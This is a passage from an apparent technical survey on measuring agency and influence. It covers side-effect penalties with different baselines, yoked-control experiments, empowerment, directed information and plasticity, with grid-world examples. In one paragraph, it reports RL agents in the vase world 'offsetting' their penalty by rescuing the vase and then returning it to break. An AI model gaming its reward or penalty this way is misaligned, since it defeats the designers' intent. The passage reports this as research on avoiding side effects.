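Over a longer run, there is a further choice of when the inaction begins. Researchers have studied this mainly in order to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step. The penalty depends on how far the current state departs from a baseline, for which they consider three options:

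- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the run began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action.

We can apply all three to the corridor. Suppose the block moves right, right, left, left, left, right, as in the earlier record, and the baselines use the same random numbers as the real run. The table shows how far the block is from where each baseline puts it:

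| Agent and time | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, after step 2 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Follower or forecaster, after step 2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pusher, after step 6 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Follower or forecaster, after step 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the starting state as the baseline, the follower and the forecaster appear to have moved the block two cells by step 2. After step 6, the block is back where it began, so both of the longer comparisons give the pusher an effect of zero, and only the stepwise baseline counts all six of its pushes.

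Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate the consequences in two grid worlds with conveyor belts. In the first, the belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal, which it can do just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Under the starting-state baseline, the sushi being eaten counts as an effect of the agent's actions. In the second, the belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off.

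The main measure of departure from the baseline is relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent could reach each possible state. Simple learning agents trained with various penalties received scores from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best behaviour, averaged over 20 runs. In the sushi world, agents without a penalty scored 0.8. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, they scored 0, because they learned to remove the sushi so that nobody could eat it. With either inaction baseline, they did almost as well as possible.

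In the vase world, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase is a departure at every step after the agent saves it. Agents with the usual form of the penalty therefore took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put it back to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. They scored 0, while agents with no penalty scored 0.98. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs a penalty only once for each action, and agents left the vase where it was safe.

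The inaction baseline measures the agent's effect correctly here, since the vase is intact because of the agent. The problem is penalising that good effect repeatedly. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) distinguishes cases in which offsetting is undesirable from cases in which it is desirable. An agent that opens a door to fetch something, for example, should probably offset that effect by closing the door again.

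The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it breaks, the baseline also starts with the vase on the belt, so it breaks there too and no single action appears to have broken it. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by simulating what would happen with no further actions from both the current state and the baseline state. Just after the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first simulation but not in the second.

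The stepwise baseline also depends on what doing nothing means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent would then get no penalty for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A baseline of following the road would work better, but someone has to specify such a baseline for each task.

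### A second agent with the same observations

We can also compare an agent with another that receives the same observations but has no control over them. Psychologists call this a yoked control. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein used one with pairs of kittens they had raised in the dark. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around so both received equivalent visual stimulation. After eight weeks, the walking kittens could tell the deep side of an apparent drop from the shallow side, but the passive ones showed no sign of this.

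Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement is necessary for developing visual skills. Later researchers had trouble replicating the result. In 1988, Walk and colleagues gave passive kittens something interesting to watch, toy cars racing on a track, and these kittens did learn to distinguish depth. The passive kittens in the original experiment may have paid less attention than the active ones. So giving two subjects the same input doesn't guarantee that they differ only in their influence over it.

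Martin Seligman and Steven Maier used a similar design with dogs in the 1960s, as Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recount in *From helplessness to controllability*. One group could end electric shocks by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received shocks that began and ended at the same times as those of a partner in the first group, but its actions had no effect on them. A third group received no shocks. The researchers then put the dogs in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs from the second group failed to learn this, while the other two groups learned it well.

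The third group shows which effects come from the shocks themselves. In later experiments with rats, both shocked groups ran less on an exercise wheel and lost some of their preference for sugar, so control made no difference to either effect. Without unshocked rats for comparison, the experimenters would have seen two groups behaving alike and might have concluded that the shocks did nothing.

Baratta and colleagues define control by comparing the probability of an outcome if the animal acts with its probability if the animal doesn't. If the two are equal for every action, the animal has no control. Wilkins and Stathis make the same comparison with doing nothing. The original theory was that the yoked animals learned they had no control. Baratta and colleagues now think that prolonged shock produces passivity by itself, and that the animals with control avoid it because their brains detect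 that control. The design shows that control makes a difference, but not which group has learned something.

In a grid world, we can build a yoked control by recording everything the pusher observes and playing it to a second agent whose actions have no effect. Both agents see the block move left and right in the same way, so any measure that uses only the observations must give them the same score, even though the pusher has complete influence over the block and the second agent has none. A third agent, corresponding to the dogs that received no shocks, could watch a block that never moves.

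The second agent needs its own random numbers. If it were a copy of the pusher with the same seed, it would make the same move at every step, and its moves would match the block's perfectly. Like the forecaster, it would predict the block's moves without causing them, but because of the shared seed rather than the light.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modelled their study on the kitten experiment. An active agent played Atari games and learned from the results, while a passive agent with the same kind of network trained on exactly the same data in the same order. When the passive agent played the games itself for evaluation, it usually did much worse than the active agent. Across 57 games, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average.

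They then removed one obvious difference by copying a trained agent, including its network. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy continued training on the original's play. The copy started as a good player but quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to actions that the data rarely include. A network can greatly overestimate the value of such an action. An active agent would try the action, receive less reward than it predicted, and correct its estimate, but a passive agent never gets this correction. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive one did better. Unlike the yoked dogs, the passive agent had a record of which actions its partner took and what rewards followed, but it could not test its own estimates by acting on them.

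Critics of yoked designs argue more generally that because the active subject's actions determine when events occur, the events may fit its own condition at that moment but not its partner's. Random variation between or within subjects can then produce a systematic difference between the groups, even if control has no effect. Some critics think no change to the design can fix this. Copying an agent removes initial differences between the subjects, but the two can still diverge once they begin to learn or act separately.

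### Changing the environment instead of the action

Forcing an agent's actions tests what the agent influences. Changing the environment and watching the agent tests what it responds to. In the corridor, these interventions give quite different results:

| What the experimenter forces | Pusher's world | Follower's world | Forecaster's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's move | The block moves with the agent | No effect on the block | No effect on the block |
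| The block's move | No effect on the agent | The agent copies it one step later | No effect on the agent |
| The light | There is no light | There is no light | The agent and the block both follow it |

Déletang and colleagues tested what agents respond to in a T-shaped maze with a reward at one end of the crossbar. The floor was always grass when the reward was on one side and sand when it was on the other. They had trained agent A only in mazes with this pairing and agent B in mazes with every combination of floor and reward side. Both went to the correct side about 99% of the time, so no one could tell from watching them whether they were following the reward or the floor.

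The researchers then moved the reward at random, independently of the floor. The chance that an agent goes left when the reward is on the left becomes an average over the two floors:

P(goes left | do(reward left)) = ½ P(goes left | grass, reward left) + ½ P(goes left | sand, reward left)

For agent A this was 0.536, barely above chance, while for agent B it was still 0.996. When the experimenters changed the floor instead, agent A's choice followed it about 99% of the time and agent B's only about half the time. The paper pairs grass with the right-hand side in its description but with the left in its results, so the labels seem to have been swapped somewhere, but the contrast between the agents is clear.

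Agent A had learned to follow the wrong thing, but it had no less influence than agent B. If we forced either agent to turn left, it would end up on the left and collect any reward there. We can't measure this influence by moving the reward, and forcing the turn doesn't show why the agent would have chosen it.

A second experiment by Déletang and colleagues involves both influence and response. At the start of another T-shaped maze, a tile of grass or sand indicates which side the reward will be on. The agent can see only one cell around itself, so it can no longer see the tile when it chooses a side. Of the two agents, only one had internal memory, but the agent without it still went to the correct side with probability 0.990 after grass and 0.977 after sand.

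The agent without an internal memory walked along the left wall after seeing grass and the right wall after seeing sand. Its position served as its memory, because at the end it could tell which way to turn from the wall beside it. The agent with an internal memory took the same routes, so an observer would see the same behavior from both.

To distinguish them, the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor and then let it continue. They ran 1,000 simulations with the push and 1,000 without.

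| Probability of reaching the correct side | With internal memory | Without internal memory |
|---|---|---|
| After grass, not pushed | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| After sand, not pushed | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| After grass, pushed to the right wall | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| After sand, pushed to the left wall | 0.996 | 0.004 |

An agent that had only lost its way would be right about half the time. The agent without memory was wrong in most runs after grass and nearly all after sand, because it relied on the new wall as it had on the old one. Its early moves affected its later observations, which determined its choice.

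Agents can come to rely on their surroundings in this way without being designed to. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports that, in five settings, agents that could see a path they had left behind used it as memory. This complicates branching tests that last more than one step. If we force an agent away from its wall and then let it act freely, we have changed its memory as well as its position, and either change could explain what it does differently afterwards.

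## How much could an agent change what it observes?

Branching a run shows what difference one action makes compared with another. But an agent can usually combine its actions into many sequences, and we may want a single measure of everything it could bring about. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed empowerment, the most information an agent could send through its actions into its own later observations.

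The idea comes partly from board games such as Othello, where a player's mobility is the number of moves open to them, and more mobility is better, other things being equal. But counting actions is not enough in general. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has no control over what it observes, so it has less control than an agent that can reliably bring about either of two observations.

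### Actions as a message

The definition treats the agent's actions as the signal sent through a channel and its later observation as the signal received. In information theory, a channel is the set of probabilities of receiving each signal given each signal sent. The mutual information between the signals sent and received also depends on how often the sender uses each signal. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information the sender can achieve by varying those frequencies, so it depends only on the channel.

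For n-step empowerment, the signal sent is a sequence of n actions and the signal received is the observation O after the last of them:

Empₙ = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; O)

The maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. The agent commits to a sequence at the start. Agents that react to what they observe along the way require a different formula.

The block on the slippery floor moves with the agent nine times in ten. An agent that chooses its direction by flipping a fair coin sends 0.53 bits per step. An agent that goes right nine times in ten sends only 0.21 bits, because its moves are more predictable, and an agent that always goes right sends none. Empowerment is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, which here is the fair coin's 0.53 bits, so all three agents have the same empowerment.

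If some actions are noisier than others, equal proportions may not be best, and a computer has to search for the best proportions. The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Salge, Glackin and Polani describe in *Empowerment* (2013). The algorithm can start by giving all action sequences equal probability. In each round it calculates how much each sequence's outcomes differ from the average outcome, then shifts probability towards the more distinctive sequences. It stops when its estimate of the capacity barely changes between rounds.

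### Why capacity can measure a cause

Mutual information is the same in both directions, but its maximum, the channel capacity, can measure a causal effect. Klyubin and colleagues explain that this is because capacity requires complete control over the signal sent. In a later paper, *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) imagine removing the agent's controller and letting a random source, unrelated to anything else in the system, choose the actions of the "empty shell" that remains. If the sensors later contain information about that source, it must have travelled through the actions.

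Salge and colleagues build the channel from the probabilities under intervention, which makes empowerment causal. Taking the maximum makes it independent of the agent's habits, but would not be enough to make it causal. If we replaced the intervention probabilities with the frequencies in the forecaster's record, the channel's capacity would be one bit, although the forecaster has no influence on the block. They therefore accept recorded frequencies only if we can rule out a common cause and any effect of the observation on the action.

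For the three agents in the corridor, one-step empowerment over the block's move in the same step is as follows:

| Agent | Chance that the block goes right under do(A = right) | Same chance under do(A = left) | Empowerment over the block | Mutual information in the passive record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Follower | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Forecaster | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

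These figures are for observations of the block alone. If the observation also includes the agent's own cell, which all three agents control, each agent scores one bit. The pusher's score doesn't increase further, because the block's movement only repeats what the pusher's position already shows.

### Counting the cells within reach

In a grid world without noise, we can calculate empowerment by counting the distinguishable observations the agent can reach. Each sequence of actions leads to exactly one final observation, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about that observation. This uncertainty is greatest when all the reachable observations are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of their number.

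Klyubin and colleagues place an agent on an infinite grid with five actions, four moves and staying put. The agent senses its own position. After n steps it can be in any cell up to n moves away. There is one cell at distance zero, and there are 4d cells at each distance d from 1 upwards, arranged in a diamond around the start. The total is:

1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + 2n(n + 1) = 2n² + 2n + 1

Empowerment is therefore log₂(2n² + 2n + 1), the same from every starting cell.

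| Steps, n | Action sequences, 5ⁿ | Reachable cells | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 5 | 3,125 | 1 + 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 + 20 = 61 | 5.93 bits |

Being able to stay put raises the count, because without that option the agent could finish only on every other cell, like the squares of one colour on a chessboard.

An agent that picks each action at random falls short of these values. After two steps, it is back at its starting cell in one run out of five, and the mutual information is 3.54 bits. To send the full 3.70 bits, it would have to choose one route to each of the 13 cells and use these routes equally often.

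### A box in the grid

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box in one cell and calculated five-step empowerment for starting cells around it. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor reported the box's position.

| Box | Does the agent sense the box? | Five-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Fixed | Yes or no | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box |
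| Pushable | Yes | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |
| Pushable | No | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box lowers empowerment by reducing the number of cells the agent can reach. An agent right beside the box cannot enter the box's cell, and it cannot get around the box in time to reach the two farthest cells straight behind it. That leaves 58 of the 61 cells, for an empowerment of 5.86 bits.

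A pushable box raises empowerment. The agent can still reach 61 cells, but it can now end in the same cell with the box in different places. For example, if it starts just to the left of the box, it can stay put, or it can step right and then back, which moves the box one cell to the right. The highest value, 7.79 bits, corresponds to about 221 combinations of final positions for the agent and the box.

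When the sensor leaves out the box, all these combinations reduce to 61 positions, even though the agent can still push the box. Salge and colleagues point out that sensing the box only lets the agent tell apart states of the world that it could already produce.

Empowerment therefore includes only influence that the agent can perceive. In *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, Capdepuy (2010) divides the path from action to observation into two channels. The motor channel runs from actions to the state of the environment, and the sensor channel runs from that state to the observation. Capdepuy proves that the capacity of the whole path cannot exceed that of either channel. It can be lower than both, as when an agent can move only a box and see only a clock. Both channels can then carry information, but none of it gets from the actions to the observation.

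This restriction suits the thesis that agency consists in changing what one observes, but it is less suitable for studying a system's effects on the world. If a factory pollutes a river that it never monitors, its empowerment would not include that effect, although the capacity of the motor channel would.

### Agency scores in a small maze

*Active Inference*, the study that uses empowerment to measure degrees of agency, calculates it in a simulated T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other a shock, with even odds as to which is where. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that points towards the cheese. Both arms are traps, so an agent that enters one will observe the same thing at the next step whatever it does. The study reports one-step empowerment in three situations:

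| Where the agent is | What its three actions lead to | Empowerment | Interpretation in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left and right both give cheese or shock at even odds, and the cue gives an arrow | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | Intermediate agency |
| In one of the arms | All three give the same observation | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | Zero agency |
| At the cue | Cheese, shock and an arrow, one for each action | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits | High agency |

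The same agent can get all three scores at different points in the same maze. An agent that walks into an arm runs out of options, but it is still the same kind of agent. The study still recommends external constraints for zero-agency agents and social or normative influence for high-agency ones. That advice requires a score that stays the same for an agent across situations. Salge and colleagues define a candidate, the average empowerment over all states weighted by each state's probability, but the maze study does not calculate it.

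The score also changes for different reasons, because the trap takes away the agent's influence while the cue only gives it knowledge. If the agent already knew where the cheese was, its empowerment would be 1.585 bits from the start, since its three actions would lead to three different observations.

The scores also depend on how the experimenter defines an observation. In the T-maze included in the software package pymdp, the observation also includes the agent's position, which makes 24 possible observations. Each action then leads to its own set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the first step. Including the agent's own cell had a similar effect in the corridor, where it gave all three agents one bit. The study suggests calculating empowerment only over observations the agent has preferences about, here the cheese and the shock.

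### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment measures an agent's potential influence. A pusher that always goes right has the same one bit of empowerment over the block as one that chooses its direction by flipping a coin. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) makes this point about agents in training. Empowerment depends only on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, so a new policy cannot change the empowerment of a given state. It can only use more of that capacity or take the agent to states with more of it.

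In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish potential empowerment from effective empowerment, which is the information that a particular policy actually sends. They trained agents on a simulated hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment climbed to the top, where it had the most options. An agent trained for effective empowerment learned a set of skills, each taking it down the hill by a different route.

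Effective empowerment can understate an agent's influence, because it depends on how varied the agent's behaviour is, and an agent can have a large effect without any variety. *Active Inference* gives Polani's example of a footballer who could send the ball almost anywhere but, in front of an open goal, will do only one thing. Similarly, a cheese-loving agent in the T-maze always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. The study gives it an actual empowerment of zero throughout, since its preferences leave only one action in each situation. Yet if we forced this agent to turn the other way after the cue, it would get a shock, so its choice does make a difference.

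High empowerment also does not mean that an agent can get what it wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) considers an AI assistant that chooses an interface for a person. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment may choose an interface that gives them broad control over details irrelevant to all their goals, even when another interface would let them achieve every goal they might have.

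The action sequences we allow also affect what an agent could do. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes only sequences that the agent's initial budget covers. On the open grid, an agent with enough energy for only two moves in five steps could reach 13 cells instead of 61, and its empowerment would fall from 5.93 to 3.70 bits.

### The choice of horizon

Empowerment can change a great deal with the number of steps. Klyubin and colleagues calculated it for every cell of a 10 × 10 maze:

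| Steps | Lowest value in the maze | Highest value in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 1.58 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 5 | 3.46 bits | 5.52 bits |
| 10 | 4.50 bits | 6.41 bits |

With a single step, only the walls next to the agent affect the result, so an agent in the middle of a tiny locked room can score as high as one in an open field. With ten steps, the best-placed agent can reach 85 of the 100 cells, and cells with high empowerment tend to be close to the rest of the maze. Salge and colleagues point out that with 100 steps, the agent could reach every cell from every other. Empowerment would then be log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere, and would no longer distinguish a central cell from a dead end.

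Objects just beyond the horizon don't affect empowerment. In the box experiment, a pushable box more than five cells away adds nothing to five-step empowerment, even if the agent would reach it at the sixth step. Extending the horizon soon takes much more computation, because each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of actions (*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, 2026). With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences over five steps and almost 10 million over ten.

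A suitable horizon can show where an agent loses its influence. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues simulated a pole on a cart. The agent pushes the cart left or right ten times and then observes the pole's angle. If the pole starts beyond a certain angle, empowerment abruptly drops to zero, because no combination of pushes can stop it from falling. With a shorter horizon, the pole might still be falling when the agent observed it, and different pushes could lead to different angles.

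### Knowledge, models and noise

An agent's empowerment can also depend on what it knows about its situation. Capdepuy describes a line of three cells where an agent can go left, go right or stay. In the middle cell, the three actions lead to three different cells, so empowerment is 1.58 bits. At either end, a wall blocks one of the moves, so the agent can reach only two cells and its empowerment is one bit. But if the agent is at one of the ends and doesn't know which, its empowerment is only 0.58 bits, because it can't be sure where an action will lead. Going left, for example, may take it to the middle or leave it where it is.

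An agent can have zero empowerment over something it influences if it lacks the right information. When a hidden coin decides whether the block moves with the agent or against it, the agent's empowerment over the block is zero. If the agent can see the coin before it acts, its empowerment is one bit. Having more information before acting never lowers empowerment.

An agent with a wrong model can overestimate or underestimate its own empowerment. A forecaster that inferred from its record that the block goes wherever the forecaster goes would calculate one bit when the correct figure is zero. A pusher that believed the block moved by itself would calculate zero when the correct figure is one bit. *Active Inference* calls the figure based on the agent's beliefs subjective empowerment and the one based on the true probabilities objective empowerment. In a small simulation, the experimenter can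 calculate both.

Noise lowers empowerment because it makes the results of different actions harder to tell apart. In an example from Capdepuy, an agent has two actions with two outcomes, and its empowerment is one bit if each action always produces its own outcome. If each action produces that outcome only three times out of four, empowerment falls to about 0.19 bits, and if it does so only half the time, it falls to zero. Zero empowerment can therefore mean either that the observation never changes or that it changes at random whatever the agent does.

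Without noise, however, empowerment can be infinite when actions and observations are continuous. If an agent could set a dial to any real number and read it back exactly, it could send unlimited information. The modeller therefore has to assume some noise or sort the readings into bins, and the choice affects the result. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line 0.2 units at a time, and the modeller rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent has the same control over its position at 1.0 and 1.5, but it seems to have more empowerment at 1.5 because a single step from there can change the rounded value, while a single step from 1.0 cannot.

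## How can influence be separated from responsiveness when both occur at once?

Most agents react to what they observe while they are still acting, so information passes both ways between agent and environment. Mutual information does not distinguish the two directions. Directed information separates them using the order of events in time. James Massey gave it its present form in 1990. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Hans Marko, who studied two-way communication in the 1960s and applied his measures to the behaviour of two monkeys. In a pattern Marko called "dictator", one monkey's actions were harder to predict than the other's and gave more information about what the other would do next.

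### Sorting shared information by time

Suppose each step begins with an action, A, and ends with an observation, O. Over n steps, the directed information from actions to observations is a sum of n terms:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The i-th term is the number of bits of information the agent's actions so far give about the new observation to someone who already knows all the earlier ones. Actions after step i don't count, so an agent gets no credit for copying the observation later. It also gets no credit for anything the earlier observations would have predicted.

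The directed information from observations to actions is:

I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁)

This sum starts at i = 2, because the first action comes before any observation. According to Massey's conservation law, the two directions add up to the mutual information:

I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A)

To see why, we can read the record in order: A₁, O₁, A₂, O₂ and so on. Each new entry shares some information with the other sequence's entries up to that point. That information goes into the first sum if the new entry is an observation and into the second if it is an action.

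Over ten steps in the corridor, earlier moves don't predict the next move of the pusher's block, but the pusher's action in the same step does. Each step therefore adds one bit, for a total of 10 bits from actions to observations. A coin flip decides each of the pusher's actions, so no information flows from observations to actions. The follower's moves don't help predict the block's next move, but each one after the first repeats the block's previous move, which gives 9 bits from observations to actions.

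An agent can also both influence what it observes and respond to it. Suppose a turn-taking agent chooses its move by coin flip on odd steps, and the block moves with it. On even steps, the block moves by its own coin flip, and the agent copies the block's move from two steps earlier. Over ten steps, the agent leads on five and copies on four, since it has nothing to copy at step 2.

| Agent | Actions to observations | Observations to actions | Mutual information |
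|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Follower | 0 bits | 9 bits | 9 bits |
| Turn-taker | 5 bits | 4 bits | 9 bits |
| Forecaster | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |

Mutual information is the same for the follower and the turn-taker, but directed information is different for each. However, the forecaster and the pusher produce the same record, so they get the same directed information score even though the forecaster influences nothing.

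The figures also depend on the assumption that the action comes first in each step. If we assumed the block moved first, all 10 of the pusher's bits would run from observations to actions. Counting same-step matches in both directions doesn't help, because it gives the pusher 10 bits each way when the two sequences share only 10 bits in total. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) attributes this kind of excess to instantaneous dependence, the information that two sequences share within a step beyond what their joint past explains.

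### Putting the light in the record

We can correct the forecaster's score by recording the light, L, and adding it to what we already know at each step:

I(A → O ‖ L) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁, L₁, …, Lᵢ)

Anyone who has seen the light already knows where the block will go, so the forecaster's move adds nothing and every term is zero. An agent that watched the light and then really pushed the block would also score zero, unless it sometimes departed from the light. If each agent misreads the light one time in ten, the results over ten steps are:

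| Agent that misreads the light one time in ten | Light not recorded | Light recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster: the block follows the light | 5.3 bits | 0 bits |
| Pusher guided by the light: the block follows the agent | 10 bits | 4.7 bits |

The 4.7 bits come entirely from the agent's mistakes, which are the only part of its behaviour that the light doesn't predict.

*Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) gives a general condition for inferring causes from a record. The condition depends on the gap between what we should expect after seeing an action and after forcing it. For the pusher, there is no gap. For the forecaster, forcing the move lowers the probability that the block goes the same way from 1 to 0.5, a gap of log₂(1 / 0.5), or one bit per step. Raginsky defines this gap as a directed information from the effect to the action. Calculating it requires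 the full causal diagram, including the light, and not just the record.

If the action does not affect a set of recorded variables, Z, we can calculate the result of forcing the action by averaging over Z if and only if the gap is zero once we know Z. Recording every direct cause of the action is always enough, which in the forecaster's case means recording the light.

The averaging also needs data on each action in each situation, which a forecaster that never misreads the light cannot supply. If an agent's choices depend only on the recorded history and its own private coin flips, positive directed information from its actions to its observations shows influence, but a score of zero doesn't rule it out.

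The regulator, the agent that holds a block on its mark against the wind, calculates each pull from its last pull and the block's last position. Once we know its first pull, we can work out all the others from the observations. Its actions therefore add no information, and the directed information from actions to observations is exactly zero. If the wind has a 1% chance of reversing at each step, the directed information from observations to actions is about 0.08 bits per step. The measure therefore classes the regulator as purely responsive, although forcing it to pull the other way would move the block two cells.

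### Transfer entropy and its critics

Neuroscientists, economists and physicists often use a related measure called transfer entropy. It is the information that one sequence's past adds about the present of a second sequence, given the second sequence's own past. Tsur and colleagues show that directed information is the sum of the transfer entropies at every step plus the instantaneous information. Transfer entropy alone is zero for the pusher, because the pusher's block moves in the same step as the agent.

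James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, argue that transfer entropy does not measure a flow of information. They define a flow from X to Y as information now in Y that we can attribute solely to X's past. We can adapt their first example to the corridor. At each step, the agent flips a coin to choose between left and right. If the agent goes left, the block next repeats its last move, and if the agent goes right, the block reverses direction. The transfer entropy from agent to block is one bit per step. Yet neither the agent's move nor the block's last move helps us predict the block's next move unless we know both. If we took the agent's moves as known first, we could just as well attribute the whole bit to the block's own past.

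In the second example, two independent coins jointly decide a third sequence in the same way. The transfer entropy from either coin to the third sequence is zero, although both affect it. If we also condition on the second coin, the transfer entropy from the first is one bit. The second coin plays the same role as the hidden coin that decides whether the block moves with the agent or against it.

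James and colleagues trace both results to a common misreading of conditional information, that conditioning on Z just subtracts Z's contribution. Conditioning removes the information that X and Z both give about Y, but it also adds synergistic information, which only the two together can give. They would count only the information unique to X as a flow, though they concede that there is no generally accepted way to measure it. They write that directed information has the same flaws.

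Their first example is less damaging for measuring influence. Forcing the agent to make the opposite move would send the block the other way every time, so a score of one bit seems right. James and colleagues also accept that positive transfer entropy implies some kind of influence. The second example is a real failure, because the measure misses an effect that replaying the same step would reveal.

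### Empowerment for agents that react

The original definition of empowerment covers agents that commit to a sequence of actions in advance. Capdepuy extended it to agents that react along the way by replacing mutual information with directed information and taking the maximum over all policies that use feedback. In the follower's world, an agent that copies the block shares 9 bits of mutual information with it over ten steps, so by that measure we would wrongly credit the agent with 9 bits of control over a block it doesn't affect. The directed information from actions to observations is zero for every policy in that world. For agents that don't react, the two measures are equal.

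Feedback can raise empowerment. Suppose a coin flip at the start of a run decides whether the agent's controls work normally or in reverse. An agent that fixes both actions in advance has no control over the block's second move, because each action sends the block left or right with equal probability. An agent that watches the first move learns which way the controls work and can then send the block in either direction, so its empowerment over the second move is one bit.

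Feedback makes no difference on the slippery floor, because each slip is independent of the last and seeing one doesn't help with the next. Capdepuy cites the general result that feedback cannot raise the capacity of a channel without memory. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that feedback can never lower empowerment either, because an agent that receives it can still commit to a sequence of actions in advance. They use empowerment with feedback to measure a person's options, since people see what is happening as they act. Salge and colleagues noted in 2013 that most published calculations left feedback out.

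### Plasticity

Massey's definition requires two sequences of equal length that both start at the beginning of the run. Abel and colleagues generalised it to any two stretches of time, from step a to b in one sequence and from c to d in the other:

I(Xₐ…X_b → Y_c…Y_d) = Σ I(Xₐ, …, Xₘ; Yᵢ | X₁, …, Xₐ₋₁, Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs from the later of a and c up to d, and m is the smaller of b and i. For example, the pusher's actions in steps 1 to 5 carry 2 bits about the block's moves in steps 4 to 10, because only the moves in steps 4 and 5 depend on them. Conditioning on everything before the two stretches removes common causes in the recorded past, but not unrecorded ones, such as a light.

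The conservation law still holds in this general form. Abel and colleagues use the new measure to define an agent's plasticity as the most information that could flow from its observations to its later actions in any environment from a chosen set. If the set contains only one environment, plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions in that environment.

An agent's plasticity in an environment is positive if and only if, at some step, the observations in the chosen stretch reduce our uncertainty about its action. Agents that always choose actions with the same probabilities, or whose actions depend only on the time or on their own past actions, have zero plasticity. The follower has 9 bits of plasticity over ten steps, although it follows a fixed rule and never learns. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) recommends reporting plasticity together with a measure of how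 much the agent updates itself, because an agent that merely reacts to its observations can also have high plasticity.

Under the definitions of Abel and colleagues, an agent's actions depend only on its recorded history and chance. To treat the forecaster as an agent, we have to include each coming light in its observations. If it makes its first move before seeing any light, it then scores 0 bits from actions to observations and 9 bits from observations to actions, the same as the follower.

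A stranger consequence is that no agent has plasticity in a deterministic environment. A robot may turn whenever it sees a wall, but if the walls never move and nothing is random, its past actions determine its observations, so the observations add no information beyond those actions. Abel and colleagues suggest that measuring the effect of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs would change this result. For instance, an agent that remembers only its last five observations may find a deterministic world unpredictable.

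### Two sides of one exchange

The labels "agent" and "environment" can be swapped, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob. Each player's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's influence on Bob equals Bob's responsiveness to Alice. If Alice has more chips, she can make more kinds of bet, which also gives Bob more to respond to.

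Here empowerment is measured for an agent under its actual policy, not maximized over all policies. The result about deterministic environments then has a counterpart for agents. An agent with a deterministic policy has zero empowerment, which is why the regulator scored zero. Maximizing over all policies would make the regulator's empowerment positive, because some other policy could use the same pull to encode information in the block's position.

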